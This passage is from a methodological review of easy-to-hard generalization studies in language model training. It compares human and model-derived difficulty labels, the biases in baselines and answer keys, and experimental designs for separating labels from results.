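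If human and model difficulty labels did agree closely on a dataset, an experimenter could reasonably use model failures to find problems that people can't label. But the zero-shot baseline would be just as circular, and the agreement could come partly from wrong answer keys, which make both people and models appear to fail.

Low agreement between two measures of difficulty doesn't show that either is wrong, because each may accurately measure something different. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) says that the DeepMath levels and a model's own success rate serve different purposes. In an experiment about human supervision, a problem that people can't answer belongs in the hard set even if the model solves it easily.

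### Why model-derived labels go out of date

The simplest reason is that models improve. Suppose one item has a Rasch difficulty of 0 and another of 2. A model with ability 0 solves them 50% and 12% of the time. A later model with ability 5 solves them 99% and 95% of the time, so the second item is no longer hard for it. The order is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 4.

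The order can change too, because progress is uneven. If new models learn to do long calculations reliably but still misread pictures, calculation problems become easy while picture problems stay hard. A Rasch model gives each solver a single ability, so it can't represent a change in order. Some items may also become easy because later training data contains their answers. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that changes in models, data or evaluation practices could alter the difficulty of their tasks.

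*RealMath* may be an example. Its difficulty labels came from older, weaker models, and the newer model o3 scored 71.4% on the easy questions and 75% on the medium ones. The paper attributes the higher score on medium questions to the different numbers of questions in the two groups, and a gap this small could well be chance. Still, the labels no longer clearly separated easy from medium questions for o3.

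Adding a few models to the original pool is a weak test of whether difficulty labels still hold for newer models. Li and colleagues added five models to their 35 and found a rank correlation of 1.00 between the old and new difficulties. If both fits included the 400 simulated solvers, five more real ones could hardly have changed the order. A better test would compare labels fitted only to old models with labels fitted only to new ones.

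Labels based on human results can become worse predictors of model performance for the same reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that these labels may increasingly misrepresent which problems are hard for models. But if few students solved a contest problem in 2010, it was hard for those students no matter how well models do on it now. As long as people with similar abilities supervise the model, the label stays relevant to supervision even after the model has mastered the problem.

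Ratings that a model assigns by reading a problem can also change between model generations. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to predict the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate, while the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. More capable models treated most questions as easy. If a dataset builder replaced GPT-4o with a newer model and kept the same cutoff, some problems could therefore move out of the hard set without any change in the problems or the people.

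## Why studies with different measures reached opposite conclusions

Hase and colleagues concluded that training on easy problems is nearly as good as training on hard ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues concluded that what a model learns at one level of difficulty carries over poorly to other levels. Kordi and colleagues suspect that human difficulty labels made the earlier results look too good. But the two teams also trained different kinds of models in different ways and scored them against different baselines.

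### Training on one tenth of a dataset

Kordi and colleagues used seven instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each of the six datasets, they trained ten copies of each model, one on each difficulty bin. They updated all of the model's weights and made five passes through the bin. They then tested each copy on the other nine bins and subtracted the original model's zero-shot score on the same bin from each score. Heatmaps show the 3,780 differences, with a row for each training bin and a column for each test bin.

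Gains tend to be largest when the training and test bins are close in difficulty. They shrink as the gap widens and sometimes turn negative. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin, Qwen2.5-14B did well on neighboring easy bins but much worse on the harder half of the dataset. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered its scores on easy questions. On ARC, scores barely changed in either direction. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, while the Llama models mostly did not. The team left out two other datasets because their bins had fewer than 55 items and the models showed no clear sign of learning from them.

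Even the six main datasets have small bins, so the change in score on any one bin is noisy. Suppose training has no real effect on accuracy but changes the result on 20% of the test items, with gains and losses equally likely. The table shows how far the score on one bin could then move by chance.

| Dataset | Items per bin | 95% range of chance differences |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 76 | ±10 points |
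| ARC | 117 | ±8 points |
| GSM8K, MATH | 132 | ±8 points |
| BBH | 525 | ±4 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,203 | ±2.5 points |

The team also fixed the random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. All nine results in each row of the table come from one trained copy of a model, so one unlucky run could turn the whole row negative. A pattern across seven models is more believable than any single cell, and MMLU-Pro provides the firmest evidence because its bins are large.

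### Rows, columns and the missing diagonal

Kordi and colleagues mostly read the heatmaps along the rows, comparing one trained copy's results on test bins near its training bin with its results on harder bins. This mixes the effect of training with floor and ceiling effects. Reading down a column avoids the problem because every copy in it is tested on the same items and compared with the same baseline.

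Floor and ceiling effects can't explain the diagonal, though. They depend on the test bin, so they would produce the largest gains in the same columns of every row, but the columns with the largest gains change with the training bin. Something the copies learned therefore helps more on nearby bins than on distant ones.

The diagonal cells are blank because each bin serves as both training set and test set, so a copy tested on its own bin would be answering questions it had just been trained on. Masking these cells is reasonable, but it leaves no hard-trained score for the hardest bin, so the SGR can't be calculated.

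The nearest substitute is the copy trained on the second-hardest bin. Suppose the model scores 20% on the hardest bin zero-shot, 22% after training on the easiest bin, and 23% after training on the second-hardest. These scores could support either team's conclusion, depending on the measure. Training on the easiest bin adds only 2 points over zero-shot, which looks like weak generalization. But that is 67% of the 3 points gained by training on the second-hardest bin, which looks fairly strong.

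Some of the disagreement remains. When easy training lowers a score below the zero-shot baseline and harder training raises it above, the SGR is negative and both measures show a failure. Kordi and colleagues don't report this comparison for the copies in each column, though the published heatmaps contain the numbers needed to make it.

### Testing the claim about human labels

Kordi and colleagues argue that human labels do not isolate what is difficult for models. If a set that people call hard contains many questions that are easy for models, then the "easy" and "hard" training sets overlap in difficulty, and training on either will have similar effects. This reasoning is sound, if incomplete, because a label unrelated to difficulty gives an SGR of around 100%, as the example of randomly labeled problems showed.

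Hase and colleagues also sorted their questions by the loss of smaller models, and easy training still recovered at least 70% of the gain from hard training. On ARC, the share recovered (the SGR) fell from 97% to about 80%, so the kind of difficulty label may explain part of the disagreement, but it can't easily explain why one team found strong generalization and the other found very little.

Kordi and colleagues offer two further explanations. They used six datasets, and their ten bins allow wider difficulty gaps than two or three groups do. Wider gaps probably matter. Hase and colleagues also found that college-level scores were slightly lower after training on third-grade data than on eighth-grade data, and Kordi and colleagues note that this agrees with their own results. High-school and college questions are also neighboring levels.

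The split based on loss labels, however, already had a wide difficulty gap. Models were trained on the easiest 30% of questions and tested on the hardest 30%. On a ten-bin scale, these are the first three and last three bins, which are seven bins apart on average. Kordi and colleagues saw clear declines on MMLU-Pro at shorter distances, so the number of bins can't be the whole explanation either.

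Ding and colleagues used a design much like that of Kordi and colleagues, but with human-derived labels. For each of three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench, they divided the training problems into seven bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on each bin, and tested it across the whole range. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the contest mathematics problems, which were labeled by how many contestants solved them, and for GSM8K, with about 370 and 120 problems per bin respectively. For the Lichess puzzles, they used a small model that had learned chess from a million recorded games.

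In all three cases, the models did best on problems close in difficulty to their training problems, though on the chess puzzles the benefit extended over a wider range of difficulties. This pattern therefore appears with labels from both people and language models. The limits of generalization were visible here even with human labels, which suggests that human labels were not the main reason for the earlier, more favorable results.

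Ding and colleagues used yet another baseline, subtracting the score of a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen problems. A negative value therefore means that training on a bin was less useful than training on the random mixture, not that training did harm. A model trained on easy problems could gain 10 points over its zero-shot score on hard problems and still appear as −3 if the model trained on the mixture gained 13. Some negative values far from the diagonal are also to be expected, because the mixture includes problems at the same level as the test problems.

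The maps are less precise than they look, because the team drew smooth surfaces through results from only seven training bins and tested GSM8K on 359 problems. The GSM8K labels are also only partly model-derived.

### How much the models changed, and where they started

Hase and colleagues mostly put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. When they did fine-tune, they trained a small set of added weights on 160 items, usually in 12 updates. Kordi and colleagues trained every weight, making five passes through each bin with a batch size of eight, or about 73 updates on ARC and 750 on MMLU-Pro. More updates to more weights create more opportunity for a model to lose existing abilities or learn patterns that work only on its training bin. Hase and colleagues' unusually low SGR on GSM8K also came from fine-tuning.

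The results may also depend on the starting model. Llama-2-70b was a base model, trained only to continue text, and it often failed to apply information from its pretraining until it was given examples of how to answer. Easy examples can provide much of that guidance. A model already tuned to follow instructions has had this guidance before the experiment begins, so its zero-shot baseline is higher and further training can add less. The lack of change on ARC may mean only that these models had little to gain from any of the bins.

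The MATH experiment shows that fine-tuning can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues first trained models on the dataset's own answers or written solutions, every model scored well below its zero-shot baseline. They therefore had Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B write new solutions, and replaced the originals wherever the new solutions reached the right answer. Training on these solutions, which were in the models' own style, reduced the drop. A score below the baseline can thus come from unfamiliar training text, and Kordi and colleagues did not rewrite the training text for the other datasets.

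The repair also let model failure affect the training data, because a problem kept its original solution if the solution-writing model never got it right. Most of these problems were presumably in the hardest bins, which contain the problems that language models most often fail. The copies trained on hard problems may therefore have learned from worse solutions than the copies trained on easy ones, though Kordi and colleagues don't say how many original solutions remained.

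They also cut off every answer at 256 tokens. A model that writes long explanations could reach that limit before finishing a mathematics problem and get no credit. Training on short solutions would then raise its score without making it better at mathematics, however easy or hard those solutions were. This could account for some of the Qwen models' broad improvement on GSM8K, although the Llama models didn't benefit in the same way.

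### How model-derived bins could produce a diagonal

Sorting training items by how often models fail them can also sort them by something other than difficulty, such as the correct answer. If most models answer "no" too often on a yes-or-no task, as they may have done on StrategyQA, the Rasch model puts mostly questions whose correct answer is "no" in the easy bins and mostly questions whose correct answer is "yes" in the hard ones.

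Suppose 90% of the answers in the easiest bin are "no" and 90% in the hardest are "yes". A copy that learns only to give the most common answer in its training bin would score 90% on that bin and 10% on the one at the opposite end. Neighboring bins have similar mixtures of answers, so the copy would also do well on those. The heatmap would show gains near the diagonal and losses in the corners farthest from it, even if all the questions required the same reasoning.

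BBH, where training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy questions, contains yes-or-no and true-or-false tasks. Nobody has tested this explanation there. Counting how often each answer is correct in each bin would be a simple first check. The explanation is less plausible for GSM8K and MATH, where a model has to produce the answer itself.

Subject matter could have a similar effect. BBH is a collection of different tasks, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. If language models do well at one task and badly at another, the two will end up in different bins. Training on a bin would then teach the tasks it contains, and neighboring bins would have more questions of the same kind than distant ones. Some of the drop in performance attributed to a difficulty gap may therefore come from switching tasks. Human labels can have this problem too. The contests behind the mathematics labels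 of Ding and colleagues range from middle-school tests to tournaments near olympiad level, which require different methods.

These effects concern what a copy learns from its training bin, so comparing copies within a column doesn't remove them.

### Tested models and their relatives on the leaderboard

Whether the seven tested models helped produce the labels depends on the dataset. ARC and GSM8K were part of the first version of the leaderboard, which closed in June 2024, before any of the seven came out. The other four datasets were part of the second version, which later included results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The labels for those four datasets are therefore probably based partly on results from at least some of the tested models.

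The seven tested models' own results hardly affect success rates calculated from more than 4,000 models, but their relatives' results could. Many leaderboard entries were modified versions of a few open models, including earlier and later members of the Llama and Qwen families. Suppose such relatives make up 40% of the pool and all fail an item that 60% of the other models solve. The item's success rate would fall from 60% to 36%, which could move it several bins toward the hard end. A hard bin would then contain an unusual number of items that expose weaknesses the tested models share with their relatives, even if the team removed all seven from the pool.

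The check on Qwen3 addresses only part of this concern. It shows that the labels predict failure in newer models, but Qwen3 comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5 and may share its weaknesses. The check also can't show why the newer models failed, because longer reasoning, wrong answer keys, a shared preference for certain answers and the 256-token limit could each produce the same decline.

### Using pass rates only to choose training problems

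Selecting training problems by pass rate creates no circularity as long as the pass rate isn't also used to select the test items. The experiment then measures how well this method of building a training set works.

Pikus and colleagues used pass rates in this way. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 by reinforcement learning on a tenth of the GSM8K training problems and tested them on the ordinary GSM8K test set. The table shows each model's gain in percentage points, including that of Llama-3.1-8B, which they tested separately.

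| Model | Easiest 10% | Middle 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Hard problems gave every model its largest gain, but the gain from randomly chosen problems was within five points of that. The first three models gained little from easy problems, largely because, with this training method, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail. For Qwen3-4B, attempts had mixed results in only 3.7% of training steps on easy problems, compared with 34.1% on hard ones, or about 37 and 341 useful steps out of 1,000.

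Llama-3.1-8B started out weaker, and its attempts at easy problems differed in 20.9% of steps. It gained 91% as much from easy problems as from hard ones, whereas Qwen3-4B gained 10% as much. Training on easy problems seems to fail in this experiment mainly when the model has already mastered them and the method can extract nothing more from them. A developer can use this to decide which problems to buy, but it isn't evidence that what a model learns from easy problems doesn't transfer to hard ones.

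The "hard" problems may also have been hard for reasons other than their mathematics. Before training, Qwen3-4B usually failed about 40% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Yet it solved 5 of 15 problems from AIME, a much harder contest, when given eight attempts at each. A model that can do this probably lost many GSM8K marks for reasons such as the answer format or an unfinished solution. Training on the problems it failed would quickly correct these errors, and much of the gain would have little to do with harder mathematics.

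The results on shuffled objects are noisier, since each training set had only 12 puzzles and the test set had 125. Training on hard puzzles gave the best results for all three models, but Phi-4 gained between 28.8 and 32.8 points whichever puzzles it trained on.

Pikus and colleagues also used the AIME problems to test whether Qwen3-4B's training on GSM8K carried over to much harder material. The copy trained on hard examples solved six of the 15 problems, while the copy trained on easy examples and the untrained model each solved five. They call the hard-trained copy's result a meaningful improvement, but a difference of one problem could easily be luck.

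Difficulty mattered much less in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different training method, on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own solutions, and a stronger teacher model rates each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. The student learns from these ratings, so it needs no answer key and can learn from every solution, right or wrong.

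In one study, a teacher model attempted mathematics problems four times each, and students trained on one of three sets of 25,000 problems: those the teacher always solved, those it never solved, or a random selection. The students reached nearly identical average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Sorting problems by the student's own pass rate also made little difference. In one pair of models, the student averaged 41.4% whether it trained on problems it always failed, problems it always solved, or problems across the full range of pass rates. Training on all but the problems it always solved raised the average to 42.0%.

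The team then used outside standards of difficulty, training on GSM8K as the easy set and on the DeepMath problems that GPT-4o rated hardest as the hard set. Each set produced more than 80% of the gain from the random selection. So difficulty had a small effect whether it was measured by the teacher's pass rate or by a rating of the material. The GSM8K result is a strong case of easy-to-hard generalization, since the six benchmarks consist mostly of contest problems and were not chosen based on the teacher's failures.

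But this is weak support for using supervision on easy problems to train models for hard ones. The student learned from a teacher that was already better at mathematics, and the teacher's ratings on easy problems could convey its general way of reasoning. A human supervisor who can mark only answers to easy problems provides much less information.

### Consistency instead of accuracy

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that can solve a hard problem also solves an easier version of it. In one pair, the easy problem asks how many bedrooms two houses have if each has three. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. GPT-4 drafted the hard versions, and people selected and corrected them.

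The study's consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy problem in a pair, given that it has solved the hard one:

consistency = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

Here P is the model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt, and the sums run over all the pairs. This is in effect the model's accuracy on easy problems, weighted toward pairs whose hard problem it often solves.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the proportion of hard problems (those with many reasoning steps), and repeated each run three times. Consistency generally rose with the proportion of hard problems, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone. Hard examples in the prompt also produced higher consistency than easy ones.

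Kordi and colleagues cite this as a case of generalization from hard to easy problems, which is a fair description. It doesn't conflict with the SGR results, because consistency doesn't measure accuracy on a hard set. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving the easy problem in one pair and a 0.6 chance of solving the hard one, and that its chances in a second pair are 0.5 and 0.2. Its consistency is (0.54 + 0.10)/0.8, or 80%. If training raises its chance on the second hard problem from 0.2 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, consistency falls to (0.54 + 0.30)/1.2, or 70%, even though the model has become better at hard problems.

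Training on 2,500 hard problems also provides more practice than training on 2,500 easy ones, because solutions with more steps contain more worked calculations.

### The studies side by side

In the table, the tested model is one of the labelling models only where the entry mentions it.

| Study | Difficulty label | Labelling models | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | School grade, expert rating, thinking skill, step count | None | Easy against hard training, as gains over zero-shot on the hard set | SGR of 72% to 100% |
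| Hase and colleagues | Loss | Four smaller models | The same | SGR of 70% to 116% |
| Sun and colleagues | Contest difficulty level | None | Easy against hard training, on hard problems | Nearly equal when imitating solutions |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Puzzle ratings from players' results | None | Easy training against none, on hard puzzles | No gain, or a slight loss |
| Ding and colleagues, contest mathematics and chess | Human success rates and puzzle ratings | None | Each of seven bins against a random mixture | Best at similar difficulty |
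| Ding and colleagues, GSM8K | Language models' success rates | Leaderboard models chosen to match a student survey | The same | Best at similar difficulty |
| Kordi and colleagues | Rasch difficulty | Thousands of leaderboard models, probably including some tested ones on four datasets | Each of ten bins against zero-shot, on the other nine | Best at similar difficulty, sometimes harmful far away |
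| Pikus and colleagues | Pass rate, for training problems only | The tested model | Easy, medium, hard and random training, on an ordinary test | Hard training best, random close behind on GSM8K |
| Yang and colleagues | Step count for training, paired problems for testing | None | Mixtures of easy and hard training, by consistency | More consistent with more hard problems |
| Li and colleagues, distillation | Teacher's pass rate, for training problems only | The teacher | Always-solved, never-solved and random problems, on separate benchmarks | Nearly equal |

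## Experimental designs that separate the label from the result

Experimenters can avoid most of the problems described so far, often with little extra effort. Each of the six designs below addresses a different problem, so one study may need several.

### Fresh attempts for the baseline

When the tested model also labels the items, the experimenter can run it several times on every item and use those answers only to sort the items into easy and hard. After training, the untrained model and every trained copy attempt the hard set with the same prompt, length limit and sampling settings. The zero-shot baseline comes only from the untrained model's new attempts.

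This prevents regression to the mean from affecting the measured gains. The hard set still contains the same items, so it still overrepresents this model's weaknesses and items with wrong answer keys.

This takes extra running time, and the amount needed depends on the size of the gains. With 400 hard items and a true untrained score of 20%, luck in one round of attempts gives the baseline a standard error of at most 2 points. Four rounds halve that. If easy training raises the score to 32% and hard training raises it to 35%, the SGR is 80%, and a baseline 2 points too high or too low would give 77% or 82%. But if the trained scores are 22% and 30%, the true SGR is 20%, and the same errors would give 0% or 33%.

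An experimenter who already has many recorded attempts can split them instead. The odd-numbered attempts supply the labels and the even-numbered ones supply the baseline. The experimenter then swaps the two halves and averages the results. Each half produces its own hard set when it supplies the labels, so the trained copies have to attempt both sets.

### Labels from other model families

To keep the tested model's own weaknesses out of the label, the experimenter can take the labels from unrelated models:

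1. Group the available models by the pretrained model they started from.
2. Compute difficulty labels from every family except one, giving each family equal weight.
3. Train and test models from the omitted family using these labels.
4. Repeat with each family omitted in turn.

Grouping models by company name isn't enough. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, for example, are Qwen models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, so they belong to both families. Weighting families equally matters because a public leaderboard can contain hundreds of modified versions of one popular open model.

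If a leaderboard has stored the results, relabelling takes almost no work. It also requires no extra training runs, since each tested model needs an easy-trained and a hard-trained copy anyway. Kordi and colleagues could apply the design to their published data by removing every Qwen-based model before labelling items for Qwen2.5 and every Llama-based model before labelling items for Llama 3.

The drawback is that each family gets a different hard set, so a score of 30% for one family can't be compared directly with 25% for another. Comparing them only on items that are hard in every rotation would bring each family's failures back into the label, because each family helps to label the items in every rotation except its own. It is safer to compare the easy-trained and hard-trained copies within each family and then see whether the families show the same pattern.

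Rotation can't remove weaknesses that all language models share, and it does nothing about wrong answer keys.

### A matched copy trained on hard items

Hase and colleagues built their study around comparing training on hard items with training on easy ones. Before any training, the experimenter randomly splits the hard items into a training set and a test set. One copy of the model trains on the hard training set and another on the same number of easy items, with the same number of updates. The experimenter then tests both copies on the hard test set. Bias in the selection of hard items cancels out in this comparison, as long as neither copy's results influenced the selection.

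The two training sets should also have the same mix of subjects and correct answers, so that difficulty is the main difference between them.

The comparison uses up hard items, which are usually scarce. If chance alone makes the two copies' results differ on 20% of the test items, the experimenter needs about 850 test items to measure the gap between the copies to within 3 percentage points.

Swapping the two parts lets every hard item count toward the test score, but it requires one more training run. One copy is trained on part A of the hard items and tested on part B, a second is trained on part B and tested on part A, and the easy-trained copy is tested on both. The same swap would fill in the blank diagonal in the heatmaps of Kordi and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, each half of a bin would have about 600 items, which is plenty, but on MuSR it would have only 38.

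The difference between the two copies is meaningful without a baseline, but an SGR also needs an untrained score from fresh attempts.

### Rechecking the answer keys

Two reviewers each receive all the hard items, mixed with a random sample of easy ones, without knowing which are which. They solve each item before seeing the official answer, and never see the models' answers. A third reviewer settles disagreements. The experimenter then corrects or removes the bad items and reports the scores before and after. Including easy items guards against the bias of reviewing only failures. The hard training items need the same check.

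This review takes about 330 hours of expert time if two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on each of 500 items. Some items will remain unresolved, so the experimenter should also report the results without them.

Checking questions with a model is cheaper but carries its own risk. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate 21,996 benchmark questions from 1 to 5 on objectivity, ambiguity and the accuracy of the official answer. A researcher then reviewed 50 of the questions with the lowest accuracy rating, and agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and couldn't tell on 62%. The team removed every question with the lowest rating on any of the three scales, which was 16% of the collection.

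That was reasonable for their purpose, but it could be harmful in an easy-to-hard study. A model that can't solve a question may mark the correct answer wrong, so the filter would delete some of the hardest valid items. In the earlier example with 30 wrong keys among 1,000 items, a model that flagged all 127 of its disagreements with the key would be wrong about 97 of them. Which items remained in the study would then depend on the model's failures. A better use of the model's disagreements is to choose which items people should review first.

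### Crossing human and model difficulty

When people and models disagree about what is hard, a single difficulty label mixes different kinds of items. The experimenter can instead label every item twice, once from human results and once from unrelated models, and sort the items into four cells.

In the following invented example, one copy of the model trains on items that are easy for both people and models, and another trains on the same number of items that are hard for people, models, or both. The test items appear in neither training set, and the untrained model's scores come from fresh attempts.

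| Test items | Number | Untrained | Easy-trained | Hard-trained | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, easy for models | 500 | 90% | 94% | 93% | – |
| Hard for people, easy for models | 500 | 70% | 79% | 80% | 90% |
| Easy for people, hard for models | 900 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Hard for people, hard for models | 100 | 20% | 32% | 35% | 80% |
| **All items hard for models** | 1,000 | 20.0% | 21.2% | 39.5% | 6% |
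| **All items hard for people** | 600 | 61.7% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 88% |

From the same trained copies, a study would report an SGR of 6% if it used only the model-derived label and 88% if it used only the human label. Easy training gained 1.2 points on the model-hard items, which could easily be chance, so the natural conclusion from the model-derived label alone would be that easy training doesn't help on hard problems.

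The difference comes from one cell, the items that people find easy and models find hard, such as counting objects in a cluttered picture. Easy training failed on these items, and they make up 90% of the model-hard items, so they dominate the pooled result. A developer has the least need of easy-to-hard generalization for these items, because people can label them.

The 88% also calls for caution because it comes mostly from items that the untrained model already solved 70% of the time. The cell that is hard for both is the more demanding test. Easy training gained 12 of a possible 15 points there, but the cell has only 100 items, so three fewer correct answers would lower the SGR from 80% to 60%.

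The main statistical weakness of this design is its small cells. Suppose the hardest 30% of 1,000 items are classed as hard under each label. If the labels have a rank correlation of 0.56, about 170 items are hard under both, and each of the two cells where the labels disagree has about 130. If the correlation is 0.1, about 100 items are hard under both, and each disagreement cell has about 200. The experimenter also has to pay for human results or find a dataset that already has them.

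A question with a wrong answer key can fall into different cells depending on the human difficulty label. If the label is school grade, a third-grade question with a wrong key will look easy for people and hard for models. If the label is people's success rate, scored with the same wrong key, the question will look hard for both. The answer keys in these two cells are therefore the ones to recheck first.

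Kordi and colleagues report their training results only by model-derived difficulty. ARC also has grades and expert ratings, so someone could reanalyze the ARC results for each combination of model-derived difficulty and grade or expert rating, although a grade is a weaker label than a human success rate.

### Rating what an item demands

Raters can also judge what an item requires before any model attempts it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for these judgments. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each rubric describes levels from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or above, with three example items per level. Each step up is meant to cut the share of people who could succeed to about a tenth. A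 separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

An item can be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for social understanding, so the ratings don't directly sort items into easy and hard. One solution is to choose a single demand, such as logical reasoning, and drop every item on which another demand is higher. The experimenter then trains on low levels and tests on high ones. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of selection to plot how models' accuracy falls as one demand rises. The selection discards a lot of data, leaving only 3,785 of their 16,108 items for knowledge of natural science.

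They tested how well the ratings predict which questions a model will solve, but did not train models on low-demand questions and test them on high-demand ones. GPT-4o rated questions from 20 benchmarks, and 15 models answered them. For each model, the team trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and the model's results for some questions, then tested it on others. They measured the chance that the predictor gives a solved question a higher probability of success than a failed one, where guessing would score 0.5.

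| Questions used to test the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 |

The ratings clearly help predict what is hard for models. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text only matched the ratings-based predictor on familiar tasks and did slightly worse, at 0.79, on new ones. But some of the ratings' predictive power has little to do with the skills an item requires. The ratings-based predictor still scored 0.74 on familiar tasks when it used only the ratings for unusualness, length and guessability.

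These predictors learn from the tested model's own successes and failures, so labeling items by their predicted success would again produce a model-derived label. To keep the ratings independent, the experimenter has to fix the rule that turns them into "easy" and "hard" before looking at any model's results. Model results can also affect which items are selected. Zhou and colleagues included only benchmarks on which models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75%, so model failure partly determined which benchmarks were in the pool, though not how hard any item was rated.

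#### Does a model rater bring the dependence back?

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 tested models. If it gave high ratings to the questions it couldn't answer, the ratings would partly reflect its own failures.

Several checks suggest that this was not a large problem. Five of the researchers rated a sample of items by hand, then discussed their ratings and agreed on a final one for each item. GPT-4o's agreement with these final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion was 0.83.

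Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report the other checks in the supplement to the *Nature* version, where they repeated the analysis with different raters. On familiar tasks, ratings from DeepSeek-V3 predicted success about as well as GPT-4o's, and ratings from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.80. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the tested models with all three raters, so its predictability didn't come from rating its own test. Its disagreements with the human ratings also correlated little with its failures, but with about 50 items per rubric, this check could easily miss a correlation of 0.2.

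The rubrics also seem to help. When the team instead asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, the prediction score on familiar tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

However, all three raters are language models and may share mistakes that swapping one for another can't reveal. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a hint of this from essay marking, where three automated raters scored each of six aspects of writing between half a level and two levels below human raters on average. If every item's score shifts by the same amount, the order stays the same, but items near a fixed cutoff still change sides.

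A shared mistake in rating may also have a different effect from a shared failure to answer. A model that overlooks the catch in a question may rate it as easy and then get it wrong. The question would go into the easy set, so it wouldn't lower the zero-shot score on the hard set. A model that finds a question confusing may instead rate it as harder than it is. We don't know which happens more often, so the sensible precaution is to use a rater from a family unrelated to the tested model and have people rate a sample.

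Having people rate every item on every rubric is slow. Zhou and colleagues report that rating 50 items on one rubric usually took 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, one person would need 180 to 360 hours to rate 1,000 items on all 18 rubrics, but only 10 to 20 hours for a single rubric.

#### Tying the levels to human results

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, used the rubrics on items from school and reasoning tests with known human success rates. They wanted the levels to reflect how many people in the world could answer an item:

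level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer an item correctly, and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, an item that 1% of people can solve is level 2. The team estimated B separately for each demand.

None of these tests sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues prompted a language model to adjust the observed success rates for differences in age, schooling, language and health. They checked the adjustment by predicting the results of whole samples from those of subgroups, and report low errors for the best version. However, the adjustment makes the labels depend on a model again. An easy-to-hard study can often avoid it, because the relevant people are the likely supervisors rather than the whole world. If the test takers resemble those supervisors, the observed success rates are enough.

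Other researchers have used the rubrics for different purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o's ratings to pick small benchmark subsets that are cheaper to run, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the rubrics in a study of propensities, meaning what models tend to do.

### When model failure is the right label

Some questions are about models, and for those a model-derived label is the natural choice.

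One question is whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Hase and colleagues imitated this situation by using smaller models in place of the supervisor. Such a study can claim that the strong model improved on items the weak models fail after training on items they can solve. To extend the claim to human supervisors, the experimenter has to show, at least on a sample, that people also fail the items labeled hard.

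Model-derived difficulty can also be used to choose training problems. A developer who has to choose 1,000 problems from a large collection can sensibly run the model on all of them and pick the ones it sometimes fails. If the test set was chosen separately, the results can show that this selection method works better than another for that model and training method, but not that easy problems teach nothing useful.

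Kordi and colleagues asked how learning carries over between levels of model difficulty, and a model-derived label also suits that question. A study like theirs can support the claim that training at one level helped or hurt performance at another, for models of that generation.

### What a paper should report

- Who or what produced the difficulty labels, how many attempts or ratings each item received, and where the cutoffs are.
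- Whether the tested model, or any model with the same ancestry, was among the labelling models.
- Whether the zero-shot baseline comes from fresh attempts under the same conditions as the trained copies' scores.
- The untrained, easy-trained and hard-trained scores on the hard set, with the number of items and training runs and the uncertainty in each score, alongside any SGR.
- The mix of subjects and correct answers in the easy and hard training sets.
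- How many answer keys reviewers checked, how many were wrong or unresolved, and the scores without those items.
- How people do on the hard set, or on a sample of it, if the paper draws conclusions about human supervision.
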